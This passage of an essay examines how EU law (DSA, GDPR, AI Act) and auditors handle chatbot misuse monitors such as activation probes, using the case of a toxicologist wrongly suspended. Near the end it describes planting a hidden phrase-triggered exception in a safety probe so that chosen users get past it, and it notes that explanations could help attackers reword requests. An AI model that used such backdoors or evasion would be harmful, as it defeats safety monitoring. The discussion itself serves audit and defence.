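Article 17 asks for a statement only "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances", but the monitor's opacity seems a weak defence for a vague one, because the company had the conversation and could have read it. The statement must also allow the user to make effective use of an appeal. The toxicologist cannot answer "our system detected a violation", but can answer "your question in message 14 sought a way to stabilise a nerve agent" by pointing out that it sought the opposite.

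Article 17 doesn't require a person to write the statement, so a language model could do it. The explanation would have to describe the message and the policy accurately, but it wouldn't have to describe what happened inside the probe. The third view, an opaque alarm followed by a readable review, fits this rule closely.

A mistaken alarm about a weapon could also lead a company to report an innocent user to the police. Article 18 requires a hosting service to promptly tell the police or a court if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life. A company that treated every high score as grounds for suspicion would report many toxicologists doing ordinary work. Reviewing each case before reporting it would protect them and give the police information they could use.

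### Whether a chatbot counts as a host

Article 17 applies only to hosting services, which the DSA defines as services that store information provided by users at the users' request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives cloud storage and web hosting as examples. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is disputed.

The argument against is that a chatbot's user requests information instead of providing it, and the model writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept this for the model's replies but not for the user's prompts. Users write the prompts, and the service stores them so that users can return to old conversations. They see this as an implicit request for storage, and note that the DSA uses the phrase "direct request" for publishing information but not for storing it. Their case is stronger for custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT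 that users configure and share, because users deliberately upload material for the service to keep.

If they are right, the toxicologist is entitled to a statement of reasons, because the company suspended the account over a stored prompt. But some of the DSA's other protections cover only online platforms, which are hosting services that also make users' information available to the public. These protections include free access to an internal complaints system for at least six months, complaint decisions that aren't fully automated, and the right to take the dispute to an independent body. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that private prompts don't currently meet this test, while most custom GPTs do. A person suspended over a public custom GPT could have more rights than one suspended over a private question.

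The EU's most recent decision doesn't resolve this. In August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, such as assessing the risks its service poses to fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that the status of the chat function remains open. The DSA also doesn't state whether a search engine is a hosting service.

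OpenAI does more than a narrow reading would require. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT itself, along with ChatGPT Search and custom GPTs, and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the complaints system the DSA requires of platforms. OpenAI also counts warnings to users as suspensions of service in its figures. So the toxicologist might well get a statement and a chance to appeal from OpenAI, but couldn't be sure of a legal right to them.

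### What data protection law adds

The toxicologist can also rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether or not a chatbot is a host. The GDPR applies to any company that processes personal data about people in the EU, and conversations linked to a named account are personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. One exception is when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

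Whether adding a review takes a company's probe outside these rules depends on the review. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling in which the EU's highest court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the rules would still apply if a human reviewer approved every suspension above 0.95. If the reviewer is a language model, the whole process is automated, however good its written reasons are. The toxicologist's claim would be much weaker if a person had read the conversation and made up their own mind.

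It's less certain that a suspension is significant enough. Losing an account needed for work probably is, but a single blocked reply probably isn't. A case from Austria suggests that the stakes needn't be very high. A phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the assessment, and another then asked what a proper explanation would contain.

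The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company using automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, press release). It could be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Under the full judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), neither handing over an algorithm nor describing every step in detail is enough, because neither would be concise or intelligible.

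This ruling counts against the idea that simple arithmetic makes a monitor legible. Linear and polynomial probes allow an exact breakdown of the toxicologist's score, but that breakdown would consist of unnamed activation values, so it wouldn't satisfy the Court. A rule like GAVEL's would come much closer, since a person can understand and dispute "you asked for instructions and named a nerve agent".

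A company using an opaque probe could still produce a fair explanation by rerunning the conversation with small changes. Suppose that replacing the nerve agent's name with that of a common pesticide lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.30, while deleting the toxicologist's job title leaves it at 0.97. The company can then say that naming the agent mattered and that the user's profession didn't affect the score. These numbers are invented, but McKenzie and colleagues used the same method on their probe. This explanation describes how the person's data affected the result, which is most of what the Court asked for, though it can't show that nothing else mattered.

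The operator may not want to disclose even this, because an attacker could use the answer to reword a request. When trade secrets or other people's data are at stake, the ruling requires the company to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. A regulator who received only a file of weights would be no better informed than the toxicologist, so the company would do better to hand over its experiments, test results and written policy.

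The AI Act's own right to an explanation probably doesn't apply to a chatbot's misuse monitor. Article 86 entitles people to a clear account of the role an AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. But it covers only decisions based on systems on the high-risk list, which doesn't include such monitors.

### When the evidence is missing

A user with full rights may still lose a dispute because nobody reviewing it can see the conversation. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that issue non-binding decisions on disputes between users and platforms under the DSA. It complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to supply the content it needs to review their decisions.

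Those cases come from social media, but the lesson also applies to chatbots. A saved transcript would help correct the toxicologist's case more than a legible monitor would. With the transcript, a reviewer could see within a minute that the question was about treatment, even if the probe was opaque. If the company kept only the score, the reviewer could not check whether the conditions listed by even a perfectly legible monitor were really in the conversation. Privacy rules and promises to customers are reasons to delete conversations, so a company has to decide how long to keep flagged ones and tell users how long they have to appeal.

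### What an auditor can check from outside

Unlike reviewers, auditors judge the monitor across many cases instead of one. From January, OpenAI will have to submit ChatGPT to independent audits as a very large search engine, and developers elsewhere increasingly pay outsiders to test their safeguards. Auditors can learn most of what they would want to know about a monitor without reading it.

| Auditor's question | Evidence | Does the monitor have to be legible? |
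|---|---|---|
| How often does it miss attacks and flag harmless cases? | The auditor's own unpublished cases, run at the live threshold | No |
| Does it work equally well in every language? | The same requests in each language | No |
| Does it score all the traffic it should? | Logs that compare exchanges scored with exchanges served | No |
| Did the developer retest it after each update? | Dated versions of the model, monitor and threshold, with results | No |
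| Does a job title or nationality change the verdict? | Pairs of transcripts that differ only in that detail | No |
| Do its suspensions follow the policy? | A sample of transcripts, reasons and appeals | No, but the reasons must be |
| What would it do with a kind of request nobody has tested? | The monitor's rule and the accuracy of its named inputs | Yes |
| Does it contain a hidden exception? | A full account of what it responds to, or a retrained copy | Partly |

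A developer can choose among several "error rates" to meet the requirement in the first row. The DSA requires intermediary services, except small ones, to publish a report at least once a year that includes indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but the article doesn't define that rate. In the earlier cascade example, the system handled a million exchanges, correctly flagged 90 of 100 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 549 harmless ones. Its false positive rate was 0.055%, but 549 of its 639 flags, or 86%, were mistakes.

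The company could also report that 99.94% of its verdicts were correct, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.99%. Or it could count only the mistakes that users successfully appealed. If users successfully appealed 45 of the 549 wrong flags, the company could report that 7% of all flags were mistakes. An auditor should therefore ask for the miss rate, the false positive rate and the share of flags that were wrong, each with the number of cases behind it.

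Comparing languages takes larger samples than developers may expect. Suppose a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 harmless questions in English and 30 of 1,000 in German. The difference is two percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.01 × 0.99/1,000 + 0.03 × 0.97/1,000) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

A gap of more than three standard errors is unlikely to be chance. With only 100 questions in each language, and one flagged in one language and three in the other, the standard error would be about two percentage points, and the same gap could easily be chance. Covering the EU's 24 official languages properly would thus take about 24,000 harmless questions, 1,000 in each, plus any attacks. The auditor would also have to allow for making 23 comparisons with English, since at the usual 5% level about one language would look different by chance.

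Article 42 of the DSA requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official language, but it doesn't mention search engines. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine may therefore exempt OpenAI from the one rule that would have exposed a monitor biased against German speakers.

### Reproducing an old verdict

An auditor can rerun a text monitor on a saved transcript, but rerunning an activation monitor also requires the activations, which take a lot of space to save. At two bytes per number, one layer of Llama-3.3-70B produces about 16 kilobytes per token, or 164 megabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. For a monitor that reads all 80 layers, the same conversation would take 13 gigabytes.

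The developer can save storage by keeping only the transcript and recomputing the activations, but only if it still has the exact version of the model that produced them. Once the company retires that version, nobody can reproduce the toxicologist's score of 0.97. A useful version history therefore has to link each decision to a model, a monitor and a threshold, and the developer has to keep all three for as long as users can appeal. The auditor will also need access to the developer's computers, or to a service that returns the monitor's scores, because the developer is unlikely to hand over the model.

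### What only reading can settle

Tests can't cover requests that nobody has thought of, and an auditor can only test an opaque probe on sample requests. With a readable rule, the auditor could also compare the rule with the company's published policy and list the conditions that appear in only one of them, just as a reader could spot the mismatch between the two versions of GAVEL's phishing rule.

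Hidden exceptions are the hardest case for an auditor. Suppose an employee adds training examples that make a probe give a low score to any request containing a particular five-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^20 possible phrases, so the auditor won't find the right one by trying them. The probe would pass every ordinary test, but the employee's friends could get past it by including the phrase in their requests.

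A legible monitor would help only if every part of it were legible. An exception written into GAVEL's rules would be obvious, but one trained into the detector that the rules rely on would be as hard to find as one in any probe.

Auditors can also inspect the training data and retrain the monitor. This works well for a standard linear probe because, with suitable settings, its training has a single solution. An auditor who repeats the training on the same data should get almost the same weights, and a large difference would show that the deployed probe was produced some other way. A neural probe can end up with different weights each time, so the auditor would have to compare the two probes' scores on many examples and might miss a rare input on which they differ. Linear probes have this advantage even though nobody can read them, but it depends on the developer keeping the training data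 and on someone checking that data for phrases that shouldn't be there.
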